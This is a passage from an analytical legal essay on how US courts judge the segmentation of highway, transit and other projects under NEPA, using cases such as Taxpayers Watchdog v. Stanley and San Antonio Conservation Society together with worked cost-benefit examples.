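
Between cities, a planner can use the next town or trunk road as a terminus. Within a city, there may be a major crossroads every mile, and each could qualify under the 1972 list. A department could then review a long widening one junction at a time, with logical termini for each section. Placing the terminus where a road can absorb the traffic may not help either, because in a congested city the nearest road with spare capacity could be far away.

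The early urban cases did not produce a consistent method. Richmond, Virginia, planned a ring road, which has no natural ends, and a trial court refused to let officials study it in pieces of 21 and 8 miles. Another trial court allowed three separate statements for about 60 miles of Interstate 10 into Phoenix, Arizona, one for 29 miles of mostly vacant desert, one for 15 miles of farmland and one for 16 miles of city. That court saw no sign that officials had split the road to avoid the law, though this does not settle whether the pieces made sense.

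In *Piedmont Heights Civic Club v. Moreland* (1981), the Fifth Circuit heard a challenge to several freeway projects in Atlanta. The projects were related parts of one regional transport plan, and in such a dense network their end points were not enough to determine which ones belonged together. The court gave more weight to independent utility, found that each project would help relieve Atlanta's traffic by itself, and allowed the separate reviews.

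That test can be applied even where every junction is a plausible end, but a freeway widening in a congested city passes it easily, because almost any extra lane on a crowded freeway relieves some traffic. A rail line across the city might relieve several freeways at once, but it would be a poor substitute for any single widening. A department that reviews the widenings separately may never compare the rail line with all of them together.

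## Independent utility: whether a piece is worth building alone

Within a city, nearly any junction could serve as an end point, so judges have mainly asked whether a stretch of road would be worth building if nobody ever built the rest. This is the highway rule's condition of independent utility, which requires a project to be both usable and a reasonable expenditure by itself. Four new lanes that stop in a field are not usable. A $50 million flyover that saves a few hundred drivers a minute each is usable but probably not a reasonable expenditure.

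Judges have described how much use a project needs in different ways. If any use were enough, almost every road project would pass, because somebody can drive on nearly any paved surface that joins another road. In *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, looked for "substantial" independent utility. In *Coalition on Sensible Transportation Inc v. Dole*, later that year, the same court's test was whether a project would "serve a significant purpose" without its neighbour. Both phrases exclude trivial uses, but neither mentions cost.

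A project that costs more than it is worth can be a sign of segmentation as well as waste. A department that proposes to spend $60 million on something worth $40 million by itself is probably counting on a later project to make up the difference. If so, the project it has in mind is larger than the one under review.

### A bridge and its approach

One piece of a plan can be useful alone when another is not. Suppose a country road ends at a ferry landing and resumes on the far bank of the river. The highway department wants to replace the ferry with a bridge and build a new approach road linking the bridge to a freeway a few miles away. The table gives costs and benefits in millions of dollars.

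| What the department builds | Cost | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge only | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| The approach only | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Both | 90 | 130 | 40 |

The bridge is worth building alone because traffic on the country road would use it, but the approach would be useless without the bridge, since it would end at the water.

If only the project up for approval has to show independent utility, the department can review the bridge alone. If every piece of the plan has to show it, the department must review the bridge and the approach together, because the approach fails the test. Once the bridge is open, however, it counts as part of the existing network rather than as an additional improvement, so the approach passes too. A department can therefore get two separate reviews only if it starts with the bridge.

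The Fifth Circuit's *Save Barton Creek Association v. Federal Highway Administration* (1992) recounts a case about a bypass around Newnan, Georgia. The state planned to build the bypass's two phases at the same time and proposed federal money only for Phase II. Without Phase II, drivers could not have used Phase I and the state would not have built it. The trial court held that NEPA covered the state-funded phase too.

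### Four miles of subway in Los Angeles

*Taxpayers Watchdog* concerned the first segment of the Los Angeles metro, which was first planned as part of a much longer line. In 1978 the local transit district gave the federal Urban Mass Transportation Administration a draft EIS that covered eleven ways to improve public transport. The district then chose an 18.6-mile subway from downtown to North Hollywood. Its final EIS, in 1983, compared that subway with a partly above-ground version, an 8.8-mile line, and no project.

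In 1984 the federal government cut its funding for local transit so sharply that the agency could not commit to even 8.8 miles. The district proposed only the first four, from Union Station to Wilshire Boulevard and Alvarado Street. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration's *Los Angeles Rail Rapid Transit Project* (1984), an EA for the four-mile line, came with a letter describing the line as the "downtown portion" of the longer subway. The EA examined the effects of ending the line at what would have been an intermediate station on that subway, and considered only one alternative, building nothing. The agency concluded that the short line was worth its cost and would have no significant impact.

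Four months after that finding, methane exploded in the Fairfax area, several miles from the new terminus and on the route of the longer subway. Congress barred federal money for any part of the system unless the district promised not to tunnel through risk zones that a local task force had identified. The district had to abandon the 18.6-mile route. By June 1986 it had four possible replacements, all of which used the same first four miles. In August the federal agency signed a contract to provide $225 million for those miles.

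A group called Taxpayers Watchdog sued, arguing that the real project was the entire subway, whose route was still undecided, and that the agency had improperly split off the first leg. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, using four factors from earlier highway cases.

| Factor | What the court found |
|---|---|
| The segment has logical termini | The line would connect the main railway station, the business district and a densely populated area nearby |
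| It has substantial independent utility | The line would serve a badly congested centre and cut travel time across it by a quarter |
| It does not foreclose the opportunity to consider alternatives | The district was considering four extensions and could also build none |
| It does not irretrievably commit federal funds to closely related projects | Nothing could oblige the federal agency to pay for an extension without complying with NEPA |

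The factor on federal funds is not among the highway rule's three conditions, and the court read it narrowly. A California law required subway construction in the San Fernando Valley within a year of the start of work on the four miles, and the funding contract required the district to plan to fund and build an extension. This put the state and the district under considerable pressure to continue, but the court gave that pressure no weight because neither the law nor the contract could override the federal agency's duties under NEPA.

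Only one side offered evidence on utility. The plaintiffs accepted the earlier environmental studies as they applied to the four miles, did not challenge the EA, and offered nothing to contradict the district's account of what the line would do for traffic. The court affirmed the trial judge's decision without full briefing. The case is therefore a weak guide to how much utility counts as "substantial" when the parties dispute it.

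It does show that a segment can openly belong to a larger plan and still pass. The court agreed with the plaintiffs that planners had always seen the four miles as a first leg. The Southern California Rapid Transit District's *Status of Environmental Mitigation Measures for Los Angeles Metro Rail Project* (1987) describes the metro as the "backbone" of a 150-mile system that county voters had approved in 1980. But the court considered what the segment would be worth if the rest was never built, which the loss of federal money had made a realistic possibility.

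The early comparison of eleven plans makes the result easier to accept. Without it, the same evidence of utility would have supported the four-mile line, and the only alternative in the EA would still have been to build nothing. But the explosion had ruled out the plan the district chose after that comparison, and every replacement route began with the same four miles. The court thought any rapid rail system would have to serve downtown in much the same way. If so, the four miles resembled the bridge out of town that both Route West and Route East could use. If a better system would have left downtown in another direction, the routes' shared start was a sign of commitment, although the court found no facts in the record suggesting this danger.

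A similar line would now have to meet the highway rule's three conditions, because the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) shares that rule with the highway and railway agencies. According to FTA's *NEPA Implementation*, the 2026 version took effect immediately and did not exempt projects already under way.

### Benefit and dependence

Most neighbouring roads make each other more useful, and opponents of a project often cite that as proof that the roads are one project. In *Coalition on Sensible Transportation*, Maryland planned to widen about sixteen miles of Interstate 270, a busy commuter road near Washington, for more than $113 million. Officials reviewed five interchanges along with the widening but left others to separate reviews. The plaintiffs argued that these other interchange projects would help traffic move along the same corridor and had little use apart from it.

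Judge Williams, writing for the D.C. Circuit, replied that each segment of a highway network helps traffic on many others, so no project would have independent utility if such mutual benefits were enough to tie projects together. He asked whether each project would serve a significant purpose without the other, and found that both would. The interchanges would reduce local congestion and give access to mass transit even if nobody widened the freeway, and the widening alone would relieve congestion on the freeway.

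The bridge and its approach show why mutual benefit is weak evidence of dependence. The approach makes the bridge more valuable, since the two together are worth 130 and the bridge alone is worth 80, but the bridge would still repay its cost if the approach were never built. To show that one project depends on another, opponents have to show that the first would be pointless or wasteful without the second.

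*Save Barton Creek* extended this reasoning to connections with existing roads. Texas was building two roads on the edge of Austin. MoPac South was a 5.5-mile freeway extension, and Segment 3 was one of five parts of a possible 82-mile outer loop. The trial judge held that MoPac South lacked independent utility, partly because it extended one federal project and connected it with others. The Fifth Circuit objected that every new highway must eventually join an existing one. Any state road that met a federal highway would come under NEPA on the trial judge's theory.

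The court then considered what each road would do without the others. Segment 3 would link two major highways leading out of the city, relieve local streets, and improve access to homes and businesses. MoPac South would be the only limited-access north-south road in that part of the county, and the state had picked Hannon Lane as an alternative southern end point in case it never built Segment 3. The court found that both roads had substantial independent utility. Unlike the two phases in Newnan, the segments of the outer loop had separate construction dates, and the state might never build some of them.

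The court did not need to decide the segmentation question. Its main holding was that Texas had planned and paid for the roads itself, so there was no major federal action for NEPA to cover. The court recognised that segmentation normally becomes an issue only once a project is federal, but it addressed the issue because the trial judge had combined the two questions. Later courts have still relied on its discussion.

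The trial judge had also found it "naturally suspect" that Texas was using its own money for the segment that crossed the Edwards Aquifer, a source of drinking water. The Fifth Circuit saw no proof of bad intent and accepted that Texas could use state funds to avoid the delay and expense of federal review. It drew on a trial court's view that the usual factors replace an inquiry into motive "with a set of objective criteria". A state that split a project solely to evade federal law would still be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

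An objective test suits segmentation because it often happens without bad intent. But a department that splits a road on purpose can usually defend itself by making each piece useful.

### How easily a road passes

The Fourth Circuit's *Wilds v. South Carolina Department of Transportation* (2001) shows how little a department may have to prove. A 1975 study of traffic in Aiken, South Carolina, recommended improving a ring of roads around the city, and a 1989 plan adopted its proposals to widen Pine Log Road and build a link called the Eastern Connector. The state reviewed these as two projects, each with its own EA and finding of no significant impact. Nancy Wilds, who feared for her property, argued that the state should have studied them together, along with the rest of the ring.

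The court upheld the separate reviews, saying in a footnote that Pine Log's independent utility was "self-evident" because the project merely widened an existing road. The plans did move one end of Pine Log Road slightly to line up with the proposed connector, so the state clearly expected the two roads to work together. But the widening did not depend on the connector, since a wider Pine Log Road would have carried more traffic in any case. The court therefore had a fair reason to treat the projects separately.

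Under the footnote, however, almost any widening would pass the independent utility test, including each of the fifteen two-mile projects on the corridor where a railway might have been built.

In 2018 the Fifth Circuit again considered MoPac, the Austin freeway, in *Fath v. Texas Department of Transportation*. The state wanted to build overpasses at two junctions, extend another highway about four miles from MoPac's southern end, and later add express lanes to eight miles of MoPac. It studied the overpasses under NEPA but treated the highway extension as a state project because the extension received no federal aid. Environmental groups and residents wanted a single study because they feared the projects' combined effect on the aquifer and on protected species, including two salamander species.

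Two federal rules could have applied at the time. The White House council's rule required joint review of "connected", "cumulative" or "similar" actions, and Texas admitted that it had not followed that rule for the overpasses. The Fifth Circuit held that Texas didn't have to, because the Federal Highway Administration's more specific rule governed highway cases. The council has since withdrawn its regulations, so the Department of Transportation no longer faces this conflict, but the court's reading of the three conditions still matters because their wording has not changed.

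The plaintiffs argued that Texas had considered only whether the overpasses would be usable, not whether they were a reasonable expenditure. The court answered that a highway is probably a reasonable expenditure if it serves a significant purpose by itself. That is a sensible guess for two overpasses on a congested freeway, but a poor one for an expensive first piece, where comparing cost and benefit would be most informative. If the bridge over the river cost $60 million but was worth only $40 million without the approach, it would still serve a significant purpose for everyone who now waits for the ferry. A department that skipped the comparison would have no reason to notice that the bridge made sense only as part of something larger.

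A narrow project can also reduce the need to study combined effects. The court in *Fath* accepted that Texas did not need to fully analyze the overpasses' effects in combination with those of other projects, because the overpasses themselves were not expected to have significant effects. That was reasonable for a two-mile stretch of busy urban road. The same court, the Fifth Circuit, was stricter in a wetlands case, *O'Reilly v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2007). A Louisiana family had applied to build a three-phase subdivision that included about 92 acres of wetland, withdrew the application after objections, and reapplied for only the first phase, which included about 40 acres of wetland. The court held that reviewing this phase alone was not improper segmentation. But it found the EA inadequate, partly because the agency had not considered the phase's effects together with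 those of other permits and the area's growth.

### A useful piece that costs the better plan

The main objection to independent utility is that a piece of road can be useful by itself and still determine what happens to the whole project. In the original figures, the bridge at the ferry landing is worth $20 million more than it costs, so it passes any version of the test that considers the bridge alone. Suppose the department could instead cross the river downstream, beside the freeway, for $75 million and with no approach road. That crossing would provide the same $130 million in benefits as the bridge and approach together, but its net gain would be $55 million instead of $40 million.

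If the department builds the bridge at the ferry landing first, the downstream crossing will add only 50 in benefits for its cost of 75, while the approach road will add the same 50 for 30. The department should then build the approach, and the region will end up with a net gain of 40, which is 15 less than the better plan would have given it. Both the bridge and the approach were worth their cost, but independent utility compares a piece with building nothing, and the region's loss appears only in a comparison with the other crossing.

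Judge Williams recognised this possibility in the I-270 case. He wrote that if a department widens half of a two-lane road between two cities, the return on widening the rest may become so good that any rational official will approve it. He saw no evidence that widening I-270 would have this effect on the interchanges.

He treated this separately from a project that would waste money unless another followed. In that case, he presumed that officials would not build the second project merely to justify the first, because they could not recover the money either way. But a useless piece can also make the next one more attractive. If the department began with the approach road, the benefit of the $60 million bridge would rise from $80 million to $130 million. Officials would then have a good reason to build the bridge besides justifying the road. A lack of independent utility is therefore a useful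 warning sign of commitment, though a piece with plenty of utility can also commit a region.

A piece that is useless on its own can also be harmless. For example, a department might build the piers of a bridge that every plausible route would cross. The piers would be useless without a deck, but they wouldn't rule out any route.

Defenders of the test can reply that without it, or something similar, each road network would have to be reviewed as a whole. Williams's point about mutual benefits and the Fifth Circuit's point about connecting roads both support this. Such a review would also take years, and part of it would be out of date before it was finished. In the Los Angeles case, the D.C. Circuit added that large transport projects take a long time to plan and that officials must be able to adapt when money runs out or circumstances change. It saw no reason to forbid a useful part of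 a subway that had already passed environmental review just because there was no money for the rest.

This reply justifies limiting the size of a review, but not treating the utility of any widening as "self-evident." Courts could require every piece of a definite plan to be worth its cost on its own, without asking anyone to study a whole network. In the bridge example, the approach road would fail this stricter test because it is useless alone. The department would then have to review the road and the bridge together, and the downstream crossing would be an obvious alternative to the pair.

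But this works only because the approach has no traffic of its own. If factories along the approach made it worth $35 million without the bridge, both pieces would pass, and the department could review them separately. It could then miss the downstream crossing, even if that crossing served the factories just as well.

The highway rule has a separate condition to protect alternatives, but courts have sometimes used a segment's utility as evidence that it meets that condition too. In *Taxpayers Watchdog*, the court reasoned that the four miles were useful without an extension, so nobody had to build one, and many alternatives therefore remained open, including building nothing more. In *Save Barton Creek*, the Fifth Circuit noted that building Segment 3 would not require the state to build any other part of the loop. Both courts also had other reasons for thinking that alternatives remained.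 But an agency can be free to stop after one segment and still have lost the better plan. After building the bridge at the ferry landing, the department can stop there and have a useful bridge, but the downstream crossing is no longer worth building.

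## Foreclosed alternatives and committed resources

The bridge at the ferry landing meets the first two conditions of the highway rule because it joins two roads and repays its cost. The third condition is that a project must "not restrict consideration of alternatives for other reasonably foreseeable transportation improvements". The bridge ought to fail this condition because it rules out the downstream crossing.

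Of the three conditions, this one comes closest to the purpose of the rule against segmentation, because it concerns the choices that remain after one piece of a project is built. Its wording is loose, though. "Restrict" covers something less than total loss, but the rule does not define how much less. "Reasonably foreseeable" presumably includes a road in the regional plan and excludes one that somebody might want in forty years. "Consideration" must mean a comparison whose outcome is still open, because an official can always consider a hopeless alternative, and no project could violate a condition that protected only the ability to do that.

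An early approval can spoil that comparison in four ways:

- Physical: a finished stretch of road fixes where the next one starts and which way it points.
- Financial: money already spent, or owed under a contract, drops out of the cost of finishing the plan.
- Legal: the agency grants a lease, a permit or a share of scarce water, and cannot freely take it back.
- Institutional: people who have planned and defended a course tend to continue with it, even when nothing obliges them to.

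Foreclosed alternatives and committed resources often occur together, but undoing one may leave the other in place. A transportation department that cancels its contracts can still have a finished stretch of road that leads toward a park, which makes it harder to route the rest around the park.

### Two ends and a park

San Antonio's North Expressway shows the physical and financial effects. It was the subject of the 1971 case that Judge Stuart drew on in Iowa. Texas wanted a road from the airport to the city centre. Its highway department recommended two routes in 1960, and in 1963 it chose the one through the Brackenridge-Olmos parklands, which contained a zoo, an open-air theatre and two golf courses. The road would take between 116 and 250 acres of the parklands. Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving a project that used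 such parkland if there was a "feasible and prudent alternative".

In December 1969 Secretary Volpe announced that he could not justify the middle stretch. He offered to approve the two ends if Texas would study another route for the middle. Texas refused, saying no alternatives existed. In August 1970 it agreed to the study in return for federal money for the ends, and Volpe authorised the ends nine days later.

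Volpe was trying to settle a dispute with a deal that seemed fair, but it narrowed the choice of routes. The ends would stop at the edges of the parklands, so the study of the middle could usefully compare only ways of joining those two points. Moving the whole expressway elsewhere would have meant abandoning both ends.

In *San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department* (1971), Judge Thornberry wrote for the Fifth Circuit that section 4(f), the park law, gave the Secretary no power to approve a single project in segments. The court stopped construction until officials had reviewed the expressway as one project under both section 4(f) and NEPA. The opinion explains foreclosure well but gives little help with defining a project. The court did not have to decide how far a project extends, because Texas had presented the expressway as a single project at a public hearing in 1963.

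Financial commitments narrowed the options while the lawsuit was still going on. Officials made the bids for the southern end public around 20 September 1970, and the state then had sixty days to act on them or lose them. When the opponents asked the appeals court for a stay in November, only two days remained, and officials argued that new bidding would probably cost more. The court refused the stay and the state awarded the contracts. By the time of the 1971 judgment, contractors had built almost a third of the southern end. Thornberry pointed out that the case had never reached an appeals court when stopping work would have been inexpensive.

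Judge Clark, dissenting in part, stressed that Texas had put millions of dollars into the two ends of the road and into land along the entire route. He would have let the state finish the road if it permanently gave up federal money.

According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *San Antonio Conservation Soc'y v. Texas Highway Dep't* (1974), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Federal-aid Highway Act of 1973 had ended federal involvement in the highway section through the parklands. The court inferred from this that Congress meant to exempt the section from both NEPA and section 4(f).

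### Paving both sides of Seneca Creek

Montgomery County, Maryland, had been planning the Great Seneca Highway since 1971, and any route would have to cross Seneca Creek State Park. The county preferred a new alignment, Alternate 2A, which opponents said would take three times as much parkland as any other route. Before the final EIS was ready, the county required private developers on either side of the park to give up land for the road, grade four lanes and pave two. Work had begun on about two miles, 26 per cent of the route.

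The county said the paving was for access to new subdivisions, and the people who moved there would certainly have used it. Each stretch therefore had its own use, but that did not protect the other alignments. The opponents accepted that some road had to cross the park. They stood to lose a less damaging crossing, and they wanted the county to upgrade existing highways instead.

In *Maryland Conservation Council, Inc. v. Gilchrist* (1986), Chief Judge Winter held for the Fourth Circuit that the county had to comply with NEPA before building any portion of the road. Federal money had helped buy the parkland, so the Secretary of the Interior would have to approve its use. Winter thought that finished segments would inevitably influence that decision, standing "like gun barrels pointing into the heartland of the park". He took the phrase from Justice Black's dissent when the Supreme Court refused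 to hear *San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department* (1970) early. He also relied on a 1972 decision about Interstate 66 in Arlington, in which his court had warned that continued investment shrinks an official's options until considering them becomes "a meaningless formality".

The trial judge had dismissed the case at the outset, so the Fourth Circuit had to treat the opponents' allegations as true. It left the trial court to decide whether the paving in fact limited the reasonable alternatives and whether some of the paving was needed for access. Agencies later approved converting parkland to highway use. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Quince Orchard Valley Citizens Ass'n v. Hodel* (1989) reports that the Fourth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to block that decision with a preliminary injunction.

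### When spending counts as commitment

Some courts turned NEPA's duty to report irreversible commitments of resources into a test of scope. If finishing one project would irretrievably commit resources to a larger programme, the agency had to review the programme first. *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement*, a 1976 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, argues that this test largely repeats the independent utility test, because money spent on one project is lost if the programme is never finished, unless the project is useful on its own.

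The clearest example of commitment in the note is the federal programme to develop breeder reactors, nuclear plants designed to produce more fuel than they use. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit ordered an EIS for the entire programme. The research would be wasted unless someone built commercial reactors. Money and years spent on breeder reactors also could not go to other technologies, so research choices made in the 1970s would largely decide how the country could generate power in the 1990s. The note treats this as one of the few cases of absolute foreclosure.

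A part of a project that is useful on its own usually doesn't commit an agency to building the rest, but a part with spare capacity is an exception. If a lock is larger than local traffic needs, the extra size is useful only if the agency also enlarges the rest of the river system. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers proposed to rebuild Locks and Dam 26 on the upper Mississippi with more capacity. Opponents said this was the first step in a multibillion-dollar expansion of the river system for larger barges. A trial court required a study of the system, even though the new lock would have been useful alone.

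Even if it has no spare capacity, a useful piece makes the rest of the programme cheaper to finish, as on Route West. The note criticised the Second Circuit for overlooking this in a case about a 27-mile highway segment in a 280-mile corridor through Connecticut, Massachusetts and Vermont. The court first required a study of the whole corridor. The trial judge had found that isolated stretches of expressway would draw traffic along the entire route and so create demand for the missing parts. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the Second Circuit then reversed itself, reasoning that a segment with independent utility involved no irretrievable commitment. That reasoning may be correct about the money committed to the segment, but it does not address the trial judge's finding about traffic.

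The same litigation exposed a weakness in another test, whether a programme plan exists. In its first decision, the Second Circuit relied on the three states' shared long-range goal and their partnership with federal officials. In its second, it found no overall federal plan. The note objects that the need for a broad review depends on how projects affect one another, whether or not anyone has planned them together. A judge who relies on plans must either accept whatever the agency has announced or decide how much the agency ought to plan. An agency could also avoid a broader review by never putting its long-range plans for a road in writing. Still, a plan is good evidence that a later piece is reasonably foreseeable, as the third condition requires.

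The note proposed requiring a programme-wide EIS whenever the effects of the component projects "are related to one another in any way". That goes too far for roads, for the reason Judge Williams gave in the I-270 case.

### Rights, plans and momentum

In 1983 the Interior Department was about to auction drilling rights on 488 tracts near Georges Bank, a fishing area off New England. Its EIS assumed the area held about 1.73 billion barrels of oil, but the department had since cut that estimate to 55.7 million, which weakened the case for leasing all the tracts. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, thought the department probably had to supplement its EIS and upheld an order stopping the sale.

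The government argued that the auction alone could not harm the environment. Buyers would need further permission before exploring for oil, and a court could cancel the sale later if it proved unlawful. Breyer (1983), in *Massachusetts v. Watt*, replied that cancelling the sale would not necessarily undo the harm. By then the oil companies would have put time and effort into their tracts, and federal and state agencies would have made plans around them. Even if a new EIS led the government to decide again, it would probably reach the same decision, because it is hard "to change a mind already made up".

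The legal commitment here was fairly weak, since a lease did not entitle its buyer to drill. Breyer's argument depended mostly on what people would do once they had started planning. A grant of scarce water can bind an agency more tightly. In a dispute the Duke note discusses, over coal mining on the northern Great Plains, the D.C. Circuit majority said that each approved mine would irretrievably take some of the region's limited water. Judge MacKinnon replied in dissent that nobody had shown the mines would use enough to foreclose anything.

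Six years later, Breyer returned to the institutional problem in the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh*. Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on Sears Island, 940 uninhabited acres opposite Mack Point, which already had a two-berth terminal. The state would have to dredge a channel, clear land and build a causeway. The trial judge refused to stop the work. On appeal, the First Circuit ruled that a judge deciding whether harm would be irreparable must consider "bureaucratic momentum", but that there is no special presumption in favour of an injunction, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh*. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) reports that the trial court then held that the opponents were entitled to a preliminary injunction.

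Breyer's account of how officials behave is plausible, and Texas's fifteen-year attachment to its expressway fits it. But *Watt* offers only reasoning, with no evidence of how often agencies change course after starting. Other courts may have been less receptive to that reasoning. According to a Justice Department brief, one petition claimed that the Second Circuit, unlike the First, required actual or threatened environmental harm.

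Both cases were also about whether to halt a project during a lawsuit, and neither decided how large a project should be. If momentum alone counted as restricting alternatives, no first phase could pass, because every first phase has staff, plans and supporters. Momentum probably works better as supporting evidence. A department that has paved the route on both sides of a park is less likely to abandon it if it also employs a team to design the middle section.

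### A cheaper canal and land bought early

Some pieces of a project make a later option cheaper without excluding any others. In *Friends of the Earth v. Coleman* (1975), which the Duke note describes, state officials wanted to dig earth for an interstate highway from the site of a proposed canal. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the pits would "most likely" determine the course of any canal. But officials had a contingency plan to turn the pits into fish hatcheries, so the court thought the option of not building the canal remained open.

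Invented figures show how both points can be true. Suppose a canal through the digging site would cost 100 and a canal on another route would cost 95. The pits would save 15 on the first canal, while they would be worth 8 as hatcheries.

| Situation | Best choice if a canal is worth 90 | Best choice if a canal is worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No pits | No canal | Canal on the other line |
| Pits with no other use | Canal through the pits | Canal through the pits |
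| Pits that can become hatcheries | No canal | Canal through the pits |

Without the hatcheries, digging the pits would make an otherwise unjustified canal worth building. With them, building through the pits would mean giving up something worth 8, so the net advantage from the digging is only 7. That is too little to justify a canal worth 90, but it is more than the other line's lead of 5. The digging therefore determines where the canal would go, but leaves the region free to decide whether to build it.

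A strict reading of the third condition would treat the digging as a restriction on alternatives. But forbidding it would be expensive, because the highway needed the earth and this was the cheapest source. A sensible reviewer would compare the savings on earth with what would be lost by committing the canal to one route, which requires sketching the other route before anyone digs.

Buying land early is a different problem, because the buyer may say that the purchase keeps options open, and sometimes it does. If builders are about to cover both possible routes with houses, a department that buys a strip along each can still choose between them and sell the strip it doesn't need. If it buys along only one, the other route may fill with houses, leaving only the plan the department already preferred.

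The effect also depends on what the department does with the land. If it pays 20 for vacant fields and can resell them for 18, switching to a rival route costs it only 2. If it has moved people out and demolished their homes, much of the harm that the rival route would have avoided has already happened. San Antonio spent years litigating and negotiating for land along the park route. Texas later argued that those purchases were one reason it was too late to apply the environmental laws. Thornberry rejected the argument because Volpe had approved federal funding only in August 1970, after NEPA took effect.

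### How much loss counts, and who can prove it

The Duke note calls foreclosure a "sliding scale", with alternatives ranging from improbable to impossible. If only impossibility counted, the highway rule would protect almost nothing, because a state can always tear up a road and start again. If any change in relative cost counted, almost every useful road would fail the rule. Courts have used wording that falls between these extremes. Thornberry thought the two ends of the highway would at least "severely limit" the alternatives, and a California trial court asked whether finishing one project would "coerce" the completion of another.

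A better threshold is whether the piece could plausibly change which plan is best. That depends on how the loss it causes compares with the rival's lead, as with Routes West and East. In the canal example, an advantage of 7 was enough to overcome a lead of 5, but if the other line had been 30 cheaper, the same pits would not have changed the route. A two-mile widening might therefore be acceptable in one corridor and not in another.

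Nobody knows how much better an alternative would be if nobody has studied it. To find out, opponents would need traffic forecasts and construction costs, which usually only the department can afford to produce. In the cases opponents won, officials had often already identified alternatives. Texas had recommended two routes in 1960, and Montgomery County already had several alignments under review. The plaintiffs who challenged the Los Angeles subway, by contrast, had no facts in the record to show that the first four miles would foreclose a better system. A department that splits its project before anyone compares whole plans may therefore be the hardest to challenge.

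Requiring a full corridor study before every segment would solve this but bring back the need to review the entire network. Under a less demanding rule, opponents would have to name a plausible alternative and explain why the new segment would be of little use to it. The department would then have to explain, with a rough estimate, why the alternative would lose anyway. For the thirty-mile corridor, that might take a few pages on the cost of a railway and its likely ridership.

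### A decision made before the study

Opponents sometimes make a different complaint, that an agency chose its course before it began the analysis. Lawyers call this predetermination. The problem is the agency's commitment rather than the project's size, so it can occur even when the project has the right boundaries. For example, a department could study the full corridor, including the railway, after privately promising a builder the contract for the road. A larger study would not fix this, and someone still willing to choose the railway would have to make the decision again.

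An official can foreclose alternatives without having already decided on the whole project. Volpe had earlier refused to approve the stretch through the San Antonio parklands, and in an Earth Day speech in April 1970 he listed San Antonio among the places where his department had saved a park. Less than four months later, he approved the two end segments leading up to the parklands. Texas, by contrast, had made up its mind, and in June 1971 its highway commission declared its commitment to the road "absolute" and said that it would use only state money if necessary.

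Intent to avoid NEPA does not prove that a project forecloses alternatives either. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Macht v. Skinner* (1989) describes a trial court's decision that Maryland could split a light rail project into portions without federal funding, even though the state was clearly trying to avoid NEPA. The project had logical termini and substantial independent utility, and it did not foreclose alternatives.

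In *Watt*, the government suggested that a supplement to the EIS could not have changed the Secretary of the Interior's mind. Breyer rejected this excuse. He wrote that an EIS may change a mind that seemed unchangeable, and that if it doesn't, it at least lets the public judge the decision. The Secretary had in fact removed 52 tracts from the sale, 41 of them in areas that most commenters wanted left out.

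The two complaints overlap when an early approval itself commits the agency. Reviewing the whole plan before approving the first segment can affect what officials choose if they are still undecided, but if they have already settled on the road, they could complete the same review and build it anyway.

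## Connected and cumulative actions beyond highways

The highway rule applies to roads, transit and railways. Federal agencies also approve timber sales, mines and pipelines, which seldom have anything like a major crossroads where a review could end. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which wrote the government-wide NEPA regulations, gave agencies a more general test, based on whether proposed actions depend on one another or have effects that add up. CEQ has since withdrawn the test, but courts developed much of the law on segmentation outside highways while it was in force.

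### The 1978 definitions

CEQ required agencies to consider connected, cumulative and similar actions when deciding what an EIS should cover. Courts applied the same rule to EAs. Actions were connected if they met any one of three conditions, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in full in *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985). The table pairs each condition with an invented example.

| An action was connected to another if it | Example |
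|---|---|
| Automatically triggered another action that might need an EIS | A new reservoir will flood the only road into a valley, so the agency must build another road |
| Could not or would not proceed unless the other action came first or at the same time | An approach road is useless until someone builds the bridge |
| Was an interdependent part of a larger action and depended on it for its justification | Two crews dig a tunnel from opposite ends under separate contracts |

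The Ninth Circuit called this definition "somewhat redundant", and the conditions do overlap. For example, the two halves of the tunnel meet the second condition as well as the third.

The second condition could cover a case that the highway rule misses. The bridge at the ferry landing has independent utility, but the approach road cannot proceed without the bridge. Read literally, the condition connects the two whichever comes first. A department could still answer that the approach road was only an idea, since NEPA does not require agencies to review projects that nobody has proposed.

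Cumulative actions were proposals whose combined effects would be significant, whether or not they depended on one another. Ten culvert replacements that together release a harmful amount of sediment into one river would qualify. Similar actions had something in common, such as timing or geography, that gave an agency a reason to evaluate them together, as with four wind farms proposed for the same valley in the same year. CEQ gave agencies more discretion over similar actions, but advised a single EIS when that was the best way to assess their combined effects or reasonable alternatives to them. The definitions of connected and cumulative actions did not mention alternatives.

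### One study or one more entry in the total

An agency can account for a related project by reviewing both projects together and comparing plans for the pair, or by reviewing one project and adding the other's effects to the total. CEQ's regulations provided for both approaches. They called for connected actions to be covered in a single study, and a separate definition of "cumulative impact" made agencies count the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, including private ones.

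Cumulative actions fell between the two. CEQ's text called for a single EIS, but in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2015), the D.C. Circuit treated the category mainly as a way to account for effects. The court thought its purpose was to stop agencies from judging a project's effects in isolation. An agency considering a replacement airport, for instance, must assess the added noise in the context of noise from other sources. That assessment does not let the agency propose a different combination of airports and other noisy projects.

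Under the same court's airport case, an agency assessing cumulative effects must identify the area affected, the project's effects there, other actions that affect the area, the effects of those actions, and the combined effect.

### A road and the timber it served

*Thomas* concerned a gravel road in the Jersey Jack area of Idaho's Nezperce National Forest, between two protected wilderness areas. The Forest Service wanted the road so it could sell timber. It approved the road in February 1981 after an EA that covered only the road's effects. Over the next sixteen months it approved two timber sales, each with its own EA, and completed an EA for a third before landowners, ranchers and conservation groups sued. All four EAs ended in findings of no significant impact, so the Forest Service never wrote an EIS. Two federal agencies and Idaho's fish and game department had warned that the road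 and the logging together would wash sediment into the Salmon River and destroy habitat of the endangered Rocky Mountain gray wolf.

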